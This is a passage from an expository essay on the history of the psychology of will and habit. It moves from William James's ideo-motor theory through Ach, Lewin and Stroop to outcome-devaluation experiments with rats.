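The cases show that these patients relied on their eyes. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because James knew of patients who didn't fit this pattern. Some couldn't move a numb limb at all with their eyes shut. Others moved it perfectly well and could even write whole sentences with a hand they couldn't feel. James said the second group weren't really numb, because a split-off part of their consciousness still felt the hand and guided it. Doctors had diagnosed hysteria in many of these people, so the suggestion isn't absurd.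 But it lets James count patients who go astray as support for his rule and explain away those who don't by assuming they have a hidden feeling.

Surgery on animals avoids this problem, because an experimenter can cut the nerves that carry feeling from a limb. Greenwald describes experiments in which Taub and Berman cut these nerves for both forelimbs in monkeys and blindfolded the animals. The monkeys still used their forelimbs for various purposeful actions, and the experimenters couldn't find any sense guiding the movements. These monkeys and Lashley's patient, who controlled the movements of a knee he couldn't feel, show that "absolute need" is too strong. Guiding sensations may still make movements more accurate, and Strümpell's boy clearly did better with them.

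### Does anyone feel the command?

Many leading psychologists of the day thought that people directly feel the command sent to a muscle. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the best-known psychological laboratory in Germany, called this the feeling of innervation. Bain, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, and the physicist Ernst Mach also believed in it. Playing billiards makes the idea attractive, because the player seems to try out different amounts of force before making the stroke.

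James thought that the player is imagining how each stroke would feel in his arm. A person who lifts a light-looking box that someone has secretly filled with sand is surprised, so he must have been expecting a particular sensation. James added that a feeling of the command would be useless, because if the idea of a movement can call up the right feeling of command, it can just as well call up the movement. He also said he could find no such feeling in himself.

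Wundt cited patients with a half-paralysed leg, who find it as heavy as lead although it does no more work than before. He inferred that they feel the stronger command they have to send. James answered with observations by the physiologist David Ferrier. Patients who try to close a paralysed fist unconsciously clench the other one, so they may be feeling that clenching instead. Ferrier also suggested an experiment. If you hold out a forefinger as if on a trigger and pretend to pull without moving it, you will probably feel a sense of effort, but you will also be holding your breath. Ferrier said the sense of effort disappears if you keep breathing normally.

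Helmholtz's evidence came from people who couldn't turn the right eye to the right. When such a patient tries, the eye stops halfway and everything he sees seems to fly off to the right. Nothing has changed in that eye, so Helmholtz thought the patient must be judging by his effort of will. James pointed out that the left eye, which the experimenters had covered, still turns to the right because the two eyes move together. The patient might therefore be misled by sensations from the covered eye. In milder cases the paralysed eye can reach the object, but when the patient tries to point at it quickly, his finger goes too far to the side, in the direction the covered eye is facing.

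This reply is clever, but it doesn't settle the question. The covered eye is healthy and moves as commanded, so its direction also shows how strong the command was. A patient who felt only the command would point in the same direction.

James thought one patient disproved outright the idea that people feel the commands they send to their muscles, which was called the feeling of innervation. The patient, examined by the French researchers Gley and Marillier, could move his arms but had no feeling in them. Blindfolded, he held two bottles weighing 250 grams each and one weighing 1,850, and noticed no difference in weight. James argued that if the man had felt his own commands, he would have noticed that the heavy bottle needed a stronger one. But the man had no way of knowing that a bottle was heavy, so he may have sent the same command each time. He would then have felt no difference even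 if people do feel their commands.

Neither side could show whether people feel the command, but Taub and Berman's explanation of their monkeys' behavior doesn't require that anyone feel it. They suggested that the brain keeps track of its own commands and can work out from them roughly where the limb will be. James could accept this and still hold that nobody feels the command, but he would have to give up the view that only sensation can guide a movement.

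### Getting out of bed

James thought that the idea of a movement is usually enough to produce it, without a separate order to carry it out. While talking, he notices some dust on his sleeve and brushes it off without interrupting the conversation or making any decision. After dinner he finds himself eating nuts and raisins he does not need. James believed that Carpenter had been the first to call such cases ideo-motor action and had treated them as curiosities. James himself thought they showed how all voluntary action works when nothing gets in the way.

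James's main example is getting out of bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. A man lies there for an hour without moving, telling himself that he will be late and that this is disgraceful. Then his mind wanders to the business of the day. It occurs to him that he mustn't lie there any longer, and he finds that he has got up. According to James, the idea of getting up had been there all along, but thoughts of the warm bed and the cold room had blocked it. When the man forgot them for a moment, the idea took effect. James said this case contained in miniature the data for a whole psychology of the will.

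It is a good description of something that happens to many people, but as evidence it has two weaknesses. First, the man notices only afterwards that he has got up, so he may have made a quick decision and forgotten it, as Stewart would have said. Second, James claimed that whenever an idea of an action fails to produce it, another idea must be in the way, though in a footnote he allowed for tiredness and a general inertia of the nerves. Unless someone can identify the opposing idea independently, no failure to act could count against the claim.

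James had some evidence that ideas slightly affect the muscles even when people try to keep still. In a popular parlour game, a "mind-reader" found out what someone was thinking of by holding the person's hand and following its tiny movements. James also mentions a trick reported by Gley, in which you ask someone to think hard of a name, say that you will force her to write it, and hold her hand while she holds a pencil. She will probably write the name herself and believe that you made her do it.

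### Ideas in competition

James saw deliberation as a longer version of the hour in bed. One idea would lead to action on its own, but some ideas block it and others support it. The balance shifts as attention moves from one consideration to another. He noted that impatience to settle the matter and dread of doing something irrevocable also affect almost every decision.

James described five ways in which deliberation ends. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad. In the first, the reasonable type, the arguments gradually settle until one side plainly outweighs the other. In the second, she gets tired of hesitating and lets some accident settle it, such as a friend's chance remark. In the third, she finds herself writing the letter of acceptance almost automatically, and is so relieved that she throws herself into it. In the fourth, a bereavement or a fright changes her mood,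 and considerations that used to attract her no longer do. In the fifth, the only type that takes effort, she chooses while keeping both possibilities in view and feeling exactly what she is giving up.

James thought the great majority of decisions belonged to the first four types. People overestimate how often they decide by effort, he said, because while hesitating they feel how much effort a decision would take. They later remember the feeling and assume they made the effort. This is plausible, but he based it on introspection and didn't count any decisions.

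The reasonable type of decision often relies on habit. James said that it usually ends when the person recognizes the case as a kind she is used to handling in a fixed way. If the woman has a rule of never moving far from her parents while they are ill, her deliberation may consist mostly of asking whether they are ill enough for the rule to apply. Once she decides that they are, she follows it out of habit.

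### Effort as attention

James thought the effort in the fifth type is an effort of attention. Walking away from a fight is physically no harder than starting one, but it is hard to keep the idea of walking away in mind when one is angry. He gave a long list of excuses that a drunkard finds for the next glass, such as that it is a new brand he ought to know about, that someone has already poured it, or that it is Christmas. The one description the drunkard can't keep in mind is that he is being a drunkard. James said that if he can hold on to that idea, he isn't likely to remain one long.

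He summed up the struggle in two lines, with P for the propensity, I for the ideal that opposes it and E for the effort:

I alone < P

I + E > P

The formula is less exact than it looks, because we learn the size of E only by seeing which side won. It therefore can't predict who will resist a drink. Ach and Lewin later tried to measure the strength of an intention in the laboratory.

James also admitted that attention isn't always enough. Someone may attend fully to an action and still hesitate at the last moment because it can't be undone. They then have to consent to it, and James said he couldn't explain what consenting consists of. So he brought back, for hard cases, something very like the separate order that he had found unnecessary in easy ones.

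### Thorndike's attack

Edward Thorndike argued against the theory of ideo-motor action in his 1912 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, published the next year. He said that the idea of throwing a spear or pinching one's ear no more tends to produce the act than the idea of a ten-dollar bill does to produce the bill. In his own theory, a situation comes to produce an action because the action has had satisfying results in that situation, or because the person has often repeated it there.

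Greenwald is unimpressed by Thorndike's arguments. Besides the analogy with the ten-dollar bill, they consisted of introspection and a poll of the association's members, which is surprising because Thorndike was famous for his experiments. The analogy also misses James's point. James had already said that he could will a distant table to slide across the floor and it wouldn't move. He claimed only that an idea works through nerve paths that lead from it to particular muscles, and no such path leads to a table or a banknote. Thorndike's example of pinching one's ear is better, because most people can think of that without doing it. James would reply that some other idea was holding them back, but no evidence could refute that reply.

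James also tried to explain how these paths form. When a baby first shakes a rattle by chance, the movement comes before the noise. For the baby to shake it later in order to make the noise, the idea of the noise has to come before the movement. James supposed that currents in the brain always run from sensory cells towards motor cells, so the cell that the noise excites discharges into the cell that has just moved the arm, and wears a path to it. This would make the baby keep shaking the rattle until something intervened, and James pointed out that babies do repeat a new movement or word until they are tired.

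Greenwald's version doesn't depend on this picture of the nerves. The baby often sees the rattle, shakes it and hears the noise. After a while, the sight of the rattle calls up a memory of the noise before the baby has moved. This memory now comes just before the shaking each time, so the two become linked, and the memory can set off the movement. Unlike Thorndike's theory, this explanation doesn't require a reward, only that things which regularly occur together become associated.

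### Keys and tones

Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel tested such a link in *Effect Anticipation and Action Control* (2001). In the first phase of their experiments, people pressed a left or a right key many times. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone, though the tones had nothing to do with the task. In the second phase, people heard a tone first and responded by pressing a key.

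In one experiment, some people had to respond to each tone by pressing the key that had previously produced it, and others by pressing the opposite key. The first group responded faster. In other experiments, people could press whichever key they liked, and they tended to choose the one that had produced the tone they had just heard. So hearing the effect of an action made people readier to perform it, even though the tone had previously always come after the key press.

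This answers Thorndike better than argument could, because the experimenters decided which tone went with which key. Neither tone was a reward, so the link seems to have formed simply because the key press and the tone occurred together. When people could choose freely, some may have noticed the connection and deliberately followed it, but that explains the difference in speed less well. The experiments don't prove everything James said. People heard the tones rather than imagining them, and a tone only made one key more likely. James also thought an unopposed idea is enough to produce an action, whereas these people had already agreed to press a key.

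The result also shows how little James's definition of voluntary action requires. Nobody in the experiment wanted to hear a high tone, yet hearing one still made people favour a particular key. A goal-directed action depends on what a person expects it to bring and how much she values that now. A link from the idea of an effect to a movement doesn't by itself depend on how much she values the effect.

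One of James's examples shows that the same act can be voluntary in his sense and a habit in the outcome sense. Many drunkards, he says, don't thirst for the drink, may find the taste repugnant, and know how they will feel tomorrow. But when they see or think of the liquor, they find themselves preparing to drink. They have an idea of what they are about to do, which is all that the simplest kind of voluntary action requires, and they keep doing it even though they no longer value the result. James had only their word, however, that they didn't want the drink.

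### Where habit ends and will begins

James saw no sharp boundary between deliberate and automatic action. He wrote that decisions made with effort shade into decisions made without it, then into ideo-motor actions, and then into reflexes. Many everyday actions are partly willed and partly habitual. For example, a man decides he must change his shirt, and before he knows it he has taken off his coat and his fingers are on his waistcoat buttons, though he didn't will each movement.

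James thought that with practice, people think less about a movement and more about its result. A marksman, for example, ends up thinking only of the target. As evidence, James cites an experiment in which a man named Southard closed his eyes and tried to touch a spot with a pencil. Southard missed by an average of 12.4 millimetres when he had first located the spot by sight, and by 17.1 millimetres when he had first located it by touch. This may show only that people locate things more accurately by sight than by touch. But if James is right about the marksman, people can keep an action's goal clearly in mind while practice makes its details automatic.

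The American philosopher John Dewey went further in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He held that habits make up the will, and that a habit is an active tendency toward a certain kind of behaviour, even when it isn't showing. In his account, people deliberate when their habits conflict with one another or with a new impulse, and this stops them from acting. They then try out possible actions in imagination until one appeals to them enough to get them moving again.

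Dewey's best example is a man who stands badly and tells himself to stand up straight. The man has the idea and tries to act on it, but he only stands badly in a different way. Dewey took this example from F. M. Alexander, an Australian who taught people to change their posture. Dewey argued that the man can't have the right idea until he has stood properly, because only then does he know what it is like. This is very close to James's claim that nobody can will a movement for the first time. But James looked for the obstacle to an action among the person's other ideas, while Dewey's man may have no other idea in mind, and he fails because of a habit in the way he uses his muscles.

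They also disagreed about the drunkard. James wanted him to keep thinking about what he was doing. Dewey thought that if he keeps thinking about not drinking, he calls up the idea of drinking, which starts him drinking, and that he needs to find something else to do. James's own theory partly supports this, since he held that every idea of a movement tends to cause the movement.

James also quotes at length a story about the Italian poet Alfieri, who resolved to break with a woman who lived across the street, though from his house he would still see her come and go. He cut off his hair so that he would be ashamed to go out, and had himself tied to a chair under a cloak. For two months he was close to madness. Then he began to write poetry, which he said gradually freed him. James tells the story to show how strong a passion can be, but it is also a fairly good example of Dewey's remedy. However,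 it is only one man's account of himself, and two months of not visiting her may also have helped.

Dewey and James differ partly over words. Dewey counted lasting likes and dislikes as habits and denied that repetition is what makes something a habit. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that habits make up the will. But his theory does affect Hartley and Stewart's argument over whether the will is still at work once an action has become habitual. They treated the will as a separate power that could withdraw, and if Dewey is right, no such power exists. On his account, the beginner at the harpsichord deliberates over each note because her existing habits don't yet fit together into playing, and she stops deliberating when they do.

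## Ach and Lewin: setting an instruction against a practised response

In James's formula for effort, the only sign of how hard someone had tried was whether they overcame the opposing impulse. Narziss Ach, a German psychologist, thought he could measure effort better in a laboratory. He would train people in a habit with a known number of repetitions, then tell them to act against it.

### The determining tendency

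When educated adults hear the word "mother", 80 to 90 per cent of them immediately think of "father", because they have so often met the two words together. But if they have agreed to give a rhyme, they think of "brother" instead. The link between "mother" and "father" is as strong as before, so Ach argued in *On Volition* (1910) that something besides links between ideas must steer a person's thoughts. He called this other influence the determining tendency, meaning the effect that an accepted instruction or intention has on what a person then thinks and does.

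Ach had introduced the determining tendency in a 1905 book, where he held that it works unconsciously. In Ach's view, someone who decides to do something at a certain time tomorrow will do it when the time comes, without first remembering the decision. Since a resolution can work without being in mind in Ach's theory, unlike in Stewart's, a relapse into a bad habit needs another explanation, such as a habit too strong for the resolution.

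### Readings against rhymes

To measure the two forces, Ach needed habits that people didn't already have. He had people repeatedly read aloud series of nonsense syllables, such as "dus" and "rol". In some series, every second syllable was the previous one spelled backwards, as in "dus sud rol lor". In others, it rhymed with the previous one.

In the second stage, a syllable appeared and the person had to say a rhyme, swap the first and last letters or, for comparison, say whatever came to mind first. A clock timed each answer in thousandths of a second. Ach insisted that people mustn't know the purpose of the experiment. He first described this method at a congress in April 1906, according to the preface of his longer book on the subject, *Über den Willensakt und das Temperament* (1910).

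In an invented example, a woman reads the pair "lek kel" aloud 90 times over several days. Ach then tells her to rhyme every syllable she sees, and shows her "lek". Following the instruction would lead her to say something like "tek", but her habit is to say "kel". She says "tek" after 2 seconds. She usually takes 1.2 seconds to rhyme a syllable she has never seen, so the habit has delayed her by 0.8 seconds. Once she has read the pair 110 times in total, she sees "lek" again and still means to rhyme it, but says "kel". The number of readings needed for the habit to override her intention is therefore between 90 and 110.

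Ach called this number the associative equivalent of the will. It lay between 100 and 120 for one of his real subjects, who was rhyming syllables from a reversed series with moderate concentration. Beyond that, the subject always gave the wrong answer unless concentrating as hard as possible. Ach thought the method could also compare different people's willpower, once he had allowed for how easily each of them formed associations.

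The wrong answers are striking, since rhyming a syllable is easy. The delays are harder to interpret. Ach reports that response times could rise from 800 milliseconds when people said the first thing that came to mind to 2,500 when they had to rhyme against a habit. The habit can't explain the whole difference, because making up a rhyme takes more work anyway. Ach also had people rhyme unfamiliar syllables, which is a fairer comparison.

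A more serious difficulty is Ach's allowance for concentration. If the subject had rhymed correctly after 130 readings, Ach could have said that he or she was trying harder than usual. He did have some evidence of effort besides the answers, because people reported that a strong resolve came with clenched teeth, pressed lips and a sense of difficulty, along with the idea of the task and an awareness of "I will". But these descriptions don't provide a number to compare with the number of readings. Ach had measured the habit side of James's formula much better than the will side.

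He also concluded that the more specific an intention is, the faster and more reliably people carry it out. He made an exception for creative work, where nobody can say beforehand what will be useful.

### Three hundred readings and no effect

Kurt Lewin began by trying to extend Ach's method while he was a student in Berlin. He wanted to know how the length of a list affects the associative equivalent, as he explains in *Das Problem der Willensmessung und das Grundgesetz der Assoziation* (1922). He ran 31 series of experiments between 1911 and 1914, published a preliminary report in 1917, and described 12 of the series in two long articles in 1922.

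Lewin couldn't get the effect he meant to study, as Eder and Dignath (2021) describe in *Associations do not energize behavior*. People read and recited lists of syllables more than 200 times, and in some cases 300, over more than two weeks. They could recite the lists quickly and without mistakes, and could easily name the next syllable when asked. But when Lewin told them to rhyme or rearrange a syllable, they did it about as fast and as accurately as with syllables they hadn't learned in any order.

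Reading may have been the wrong kind of practice, so Lewin had people practise the tasks themselves. They always rhymed some syllables, always rearranged others, and sometimes rhymed and sometimes rearranged a third set, which he called variable. Afterwards they should have been slower to rhyme the syllables they had always rearranged than the variable ones, but they were not.

Lewin then left the variable syllables out of the practice. People rhymed one list and rearranged another, and later carried on with each task in a separate block. Lewin slipped a syllable from the other task into each block. This time people answered it very slowly and sometimes gave the old answer, after only eight practice trials for each task.

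So eight repetitions interfered where 300 had not. Lewin thought this was because people had been doing different things under the same instruction. When variable syllables are in the list, a person has to work out each answer afresh. Without them, she soon finds it easier to remember the rhyme she gave last time, and starts recalling instead of rhyming. When the odd syllable appears, she is still recalling, and she recalls the wrong answer. Lewin called being set to do something "action readiness", and he thought that a practised link has no effect on behaviour without it.

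### The door handle

Lewin concluded that repetition creates a connection but not the drive to act on it, which comes from a need or an intention. In 1926 he wrote that "connections are never causes of events".

Lewin's example was a door whose handle has to be lifted instead of pressed down. Most people have pressed down thousands of handles, so Ach's theory implies that lifting this one should take a great effort of will. Lewin thought that someone would lift it easily if an experimenter asked her to, but would press it by mistake when she was trying to reach the next room. In his view, the intention to enter the room causes the mistake, because pressing the handle is part of how she carries out that intention. James's man who goes upstairs to dress for dinner and ends up in bed would be harder to explain this way, because he had no intention of going to bed when he went up, and Lewin would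 have to say that the bedroom aroused it.

Lewin never built the door, but Eder and Dignath cite a similar experiment that Wickens ran in 1938. People learned to avoid a shock by pressing a finger down when they heard a buzzer. Wickens then changed the position of the arm so that they had to lift the finger instead, and most of them did so at once. This shows that they hadn't learned a fixed contraction of certain muscles. It is weaker evidence about drive, because they were trying to avoid the shock both times.

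### What a defender of Ach could say

One reply is that Lewin hadn't repeated Ach's experiment. Ach's syllables came in pairs with an obvious relation, such as "dus sud", while Lewin's lists had from two to sixteen syllables. Lewin also mixed new syllables in with the old ones during the test. Ach's student Simoneit tried both procedures in 1926 and found the interference again with Ach's procedure, but not with Lewin's variable syllables.

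This is easier to reconcile with Ach's observations than with his theory. If repetition alone produced the tendency, a few extra syllables during practice shouldn't have abolished it. Ach admitted in 1935 that the principle needed changing, though he still thought his measure worked if the experimenter used the right procedure.

A stronger reply is that Lewin's own theory is very hard to test. He allowed a readiness to be latent, so whenever a habit appears he can suppose that some readiness was present. Eder and Dignath, who are mostly on his side, accept that no experiment could rule this out. Lewin had warned that when several factors oppose each other, one can always explain the result by inferring from it how strong each factor must have been. This is a good criticism of Ach, but it applies equally to a readiness that nobody can observe.

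Psychologists still disagree about this. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) concluded from a new analysis of slips of action that habitual responses become active regardless of a person's goals, though people can also use them to pursue a goal. They object that no evidence could refute the claim that some goal is always at work. Eder and Dignath, by contrast, cite experiments in which an instruction was enough to produce automatic responses that people had never practised. The effect almost disappeared when people only had to memorise the instruction, not carry it out. So an automatic response doesn't require repetition, and being ready to act can matter a great deal. But these experiments don't show that thousands of repetitions would have no effect without such readiness.

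A defender could also argue that the old syllable may have come to mind, or nearly so, even though Lewin found no delays or errors. People may have dealt with it before they spoke.

### Red ink, blue word

The habits in the syllable experiments may have been weak, since they were only a fortnight old. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, used reading, which his subjects had practised since childhood. He printed the names of colours in ink of a different colour, such as the word "red" in blue, and asked American students to name the ink's colour.

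A hundred students took 63.3 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 plain squares. They took 110.3 seconds, 74 per cent longer, to name the ink colours of 100 words that named other colours. When 70 other students read such words aloud and ignored the ink, the coloured print added only 2.3 seconds per hundred words. Stroop had told the students to leave no mistakes uncorrected, so the extra 47 seconds for naming colours include time spent on corrections. The figure therefore combines Ach's two signs of habit, delays and errors.

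Stroop attributed the difference to training. People nearly always respond to a printed word by reading it, but they may respond to a colour by naming it, admiring it, reaching for it or avoiding it. Shiffrin and Schneider later tested the same principle with constant pairings of a cue and a response.

He also tried to remove the interference through practice. For eight days, 32 students named the ink colours of 200 conflicting words a day. Their average time for 50 words fell from 49.6 seconds to about 33. Less than a quarter of this gain came from naming colours faster in general, so most of it came from coping better with the words. Some interference remained, however, and the ink now interfered with reading. When the students went back to reading the words, they took 34.8 seconds for 50, but one day later they took only 22 seconds, so the old habit recovered much faster than the new one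 had formed.

Stroop's students didn't want to read the words, but the words still slowed them down, which seems to favour Ach. However, the students had prepared to say the names of colours aloud, and the printed words were names of colours, so Lewin could attribute the slowing to that readiness. Eder and Dignath cite a review in which Hommel argues that automatic responses in tasks like Stroop's depend on how people have prepared themselves.

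### Answering on the fourth tone

In all these experiments, people chose when to answer. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) points out that this lets them wait until they are no longer likely to give the tempting wrong response. A habit could therefore be present without causing errors. To detect it, an experimenter has to stop people from waiting.

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) did this in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar Phoenician letters. They practised for four days, doing 1,000 trials a day. On the fifth day, the researchers swapped the keys for two of the letters and let them learn the new arrangement at their own pace.

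At this point there was no sign of a habit, much as Lewin had found. People needed 44 trials on average to master the new arrangement, against 40 when they had barely practised the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They weren't reliably slower either.

The researchers then played four evenly spaced tones and told people to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared anywhere from 1,200 milliseconds before that tone to the moment it played. People could only guess when they had less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, and they mostly pressed the new key when they had plenty of time. But between about 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, and did so more than guessing could explain. The same people showed no such rise with symbols they had barely practised.

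Hardwick and colleagues explain this by separating the preparation of a movement from its start. The symbol makes the old response ready first. The new response takes longer to work out, and when it is ready it replaces the old one. Whatever is ready when the person has to move is what she does. If A is the chance that the old response is ready by a given moment, and B the chance that the new one is, then, leaving guesses and lapses aside:

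chance of pressing the old key = A × (1 − B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 0.8 and B is 0.2 at 400 milliseconds. The person then presses the old key on 64 per cent of trials. At 600 milliseconds, with A at 1 and B at 0.7, she presses it on 30 per cent. At 900 milliseconds, with A still at 1 and B at 0.98, she presses it on 2 per cent. The old response is ready on every trial by then, but an observer who gave her a full second to respond would almost never see it.

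A model of this kind fitted 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit did. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted 21 of the 22 better.

In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. They pressed the old key even more often when they had little time, and they now needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement. They had also become faster, which could explain the increase in old-key presses without a stronger habit. The old response was ready sooner, so there was more time to make it before the new one replaced it. When the researchers put the faster times into the model they had fitted to the four-day group, it predicted the increase closely. Ach took more errors after more readings as a sign of a stronger association, but some of his subjects' errors may have depended on how early they spoke.

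Pressing the old key could also have been a sensible choice under time pressure, because two of the four symbols hadn't changed. Someone who remembered the old key but had no time to recall whether that symbol had changed would be right half the time if she pressed it, and only a quarter of the time if she guessed. This doesn't explain why people who had practised for four days still made more of these errors than the others when they had 900 milliseconds or longer, though occasional lapses of memory might. Changing every symbol in the experiment would remove the advantage of pressing the old key.

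If Hardwick and colleagues are right, correct behaviour doesn't show that a habit has gone. A driver used to a car with the steering wheel on the other side may reach for the gear stick with the correct hand all week, then use the wrong one when she has to brake suddenly. This claim could become as hard to test as Lewin's latent readiness, since anyone can suppose a habit that never shows. Hardwick and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying when the hidden response should appear and how much practice it takes.

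Their result could also help Ach's defender explain Lewin's failures. Lewin's subjects had no deadline, so they may have had time to replace the practised response with the instructed one. The result doesn't settle the argument about drive, because Hardwick's volunteers had the same aim in practice and in the test, which was to press the right key. None of them had stopped wanting the result of the practised action, as a rat may when experimenters make its food worthless. Researchers who have tried that kind of test on people have often failed to find habits. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that those people may also have prepared the practised response but not made it.

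## Rats in mazes and at levers: testing whether an action depends on its outcome

Thorndike, who attacked James's claim that an idea can lead straight to a movement, had based his own theory on animals. In experiments published in 1898, he shut hungry cats one at a time in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the box by pulling a loop or pressing a catch. At first it scratched and bit at everything until it happened to make the right movement. Over many trials it got out faster, but usually only gradually, which Thorndike took to mean that the cat hadn't worked out how the box opened.

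He explained the improvement by the law of effect. If a response in some situation has a satisfying result, the link between the situation and the response gets stronger. The food strengthens this link but isn't part of it, so the cat learns to pull the loop when in the box, but not that pulling it leads to food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that psychologists still often use this law to explain how habits form, but that it can't explain all learned action, because animals also act on what they expect to get.

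Thorndike's law makes the odd prediction that an animal will keep working for a food it has come to dislike until it has received that food for its work a few times. In the decades after 1898, though, psychologists arguing about what animals learn mostly ran rats through mazes.

### Into the wall

In 1908 Harvey Carr and John B. Watson, who later founded behaviourism, trained rats to run a maze quickly and without mistakes. When the experimenters shortened some of the alleys, the rats ran straight into the end walls. When an alley was lengthened, rats tried to turn where the corner used to be. This looked like James's chain of movements, in which the feeling of having run a certain distance sets off the turn, whatever lies ahead.

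Watson explained learning without appealing to reward. According to *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning*, he thought an animal repeats the response it has made most often and most recently in a situation. He could apply this to Thorndike's cats, since the movement that opens the box occurs on every trial and is always the last one before the cat gets out.

The collisions show that the rats weren't looking where they were going, but not that the feeling of each stride set off the next movement. A rat following a plan with fixed distances would also have hit the wall. Lashley and Ball later found that rats could run a maze after losing much of the feeling from their muscles. The collisions also don't show whether the rats were running for the food, since a rat that is running for food can hit a wall too.

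### Ten days without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known experiment against Thorndike's view. Once a day, hungry rats ran a maze with 14 choice points, and the experimenters counted how often they entered a blind alley. Some rats found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. Others never found food and improved much less. A third group first found food on day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, these rats made about as few errors as those that had eaten there from the start.

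One meal can't have built up the right links. The meal also came after a run with many wrong turns, which it should have strengthened too. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout of the maze all along but had little reason to use that knowledge until there was food.

A defender of Thorndike could say that the unfed rats did get some reward, because someone lifted them out when they reached the end. That reward may have slowly formed the right links, and the food may only have made the rats keener to run. This would explain the sudden improvement, but it would mean giving up Thorndike's idea that food affects behaviour by strengthening links.

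Neither experiment shows whether a well-practised rat still runs because it expects food. Carr and Watson's rats had practised until they ran fast and made no mistakes, whereas Tolman and Honzik's had made only eleven runs when their errors dropped. Each side could therefore have been right about rats at a different stage of practice. To test whether a practised rat still acts for the food, experimenters needed to change the food's value without giving the rat any new experience of working for it.

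### Making the food worthless

Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge developed a test of whether an action depends on its outcome, now called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and gives some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After a few of these pairings, they refuse the pellets. A comparison group gets the same pellets and injections on different days, so these rats still like the pellets. All the rats then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

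The experimenter withholds the pellets at this stage because a rat that pressed the lever and tasted a disgusting pellet would soon stop pressing, and Thorndike's law could explain that by the unpleasant result. If the rat presses less than the comparison group even though pressing produces no pellets, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing used to produce these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Its pressing is then goal-directed. A rat that presses as much as the comparison group has a habit in the outcome sense.

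*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned to associate their sugar pellets with illness. When the levers delivered nothing, these rats pressed as much as other rats. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others. This later drop confirms that they disliked the pellets, so we can't explain their earlier pressing by saying that the illness had failed to put them off.

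The comparison group is necessary because all rats press less once food stops coming. A fall in pressing shows that the action is goal-directed only if it is larger than the fall among rats that still like the food.

In 1982 Adams reported an experiment in which some rats had made about 100 rewarded presses, and others about 500, before he paired the food with illness. In the test, the rats with less training pressed less if the food had made them ill. Those with more training pressed about as much whether it had or not.

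Long practice had therefore changed what the action depended on, even though a rat pressing a lever looks much the same after 100 presses as after 500. Solomons and Stein had needed to ask people what they noticed, but this result gave experimenters a way to measure habit without doing so. It doesn't show whether the overtrained rats had forgotten that pressing produced the pellets or knew it and pressed anyway.

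### Breaking the link

Experimenters can also leave the food as attractive as ever and make the action pointless. Suppose that a press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet in any given second, and that no pellet comes in a second without a press. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, also with a chance of 1 in 20, in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. The difference that pressing makes is

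chance of food with a press − chance of food without one

which falls from 0.05 to 0. Pressing still leads to food as often as before, but the rat would lose nothing by stopping. In a harsher version, each press cancels a pellet that would otherwise have come, so the rat has to stop pressing in order to eat.

According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, overtrained rats and people seem insensitive both to the loss of an outcome's value and to this kind of change, while moderately trained ones adapt. Later experiments suggest that this claim is much too strong for people.

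The test is also harder to interpret than outcome devaluation. Free pellets can strengthen whatever the rat is doing when they arrive, such as sniffing at the food cup, which leaves less time for pressing. Thorndike's law could therefore explain a drop in pressing without assuming that the rat knows what its presses do. A better design uses two levers that produce different foods and also delivers one of those foods without a press. If the rat cuts back mainly on the lever for that food, general distraction can't explain the difference.

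### More than repetition

James would have said that practice turns an action into a habit because each repetition clears the path further. Dickinson proposed that it depends on whether the animal experiences a connection between how fast it works and how much it gets. Early in training, a rat that presses faster gets more food. Later it presses at a steady rate, so it seldom finds out whether slowing down would get it less food.

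The way an experimenter gives out food should therefore affect how quickly habits form. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets and one that presses 40 times gets four. But if a pellet becomes available only every 30 seconds, both get about two. Rats do form habits faster when food depends on elapsed time than when it depends on the number of presses. But Bouton points out that hardly anyone has tested whether Dickinson's explanation is the reason habits appear with long practice.

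His own laboratory found that practice alone does not always produce a habit. In experiments led by Eric Thrailkill, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had learned to associate the pellets with illness. Without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

With this schedule, rats earned a pellet in only about half the tones. When the researchers made a pellet available in every tone, the rats formed a habit. They found the same with six-second tones. In one version, the rats that earned food in only half the tones heard extra tones without food between the rewarded ones, so they had more trials than the others and the same number of rewarded trials, but they didn't form a habit. Consistency also mattered in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments on people.

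Bouton's explanation connects the two senses of "habit". Animals pay less attention to a signal once they know exactly what follows it. He suggests that they also pay less attention to their own action, which then stops depending on its outcome. The researchers didn't measure how much attention the rats paid to the lever, but inferred it from whether a habit had formed. One of their experiments also fits the theory less well. When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not food was certain. Bouton suggests that the lever is more noticeable than a tone, but says he doesn't fully understand the difference.

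### Habits that changed back

Bouton and colleagues reported in 2020 that a rat's habit can become a goal-directed action again. They gave rats long training in pressing a lever for either grain or sugar pellets. Then, for a single session, half the rats got the other kind of pellet when they pressed. When the researchers later paired the original pellets with illness, the rats that had received the unexpected pellets pressed less, while the others kept pressing.

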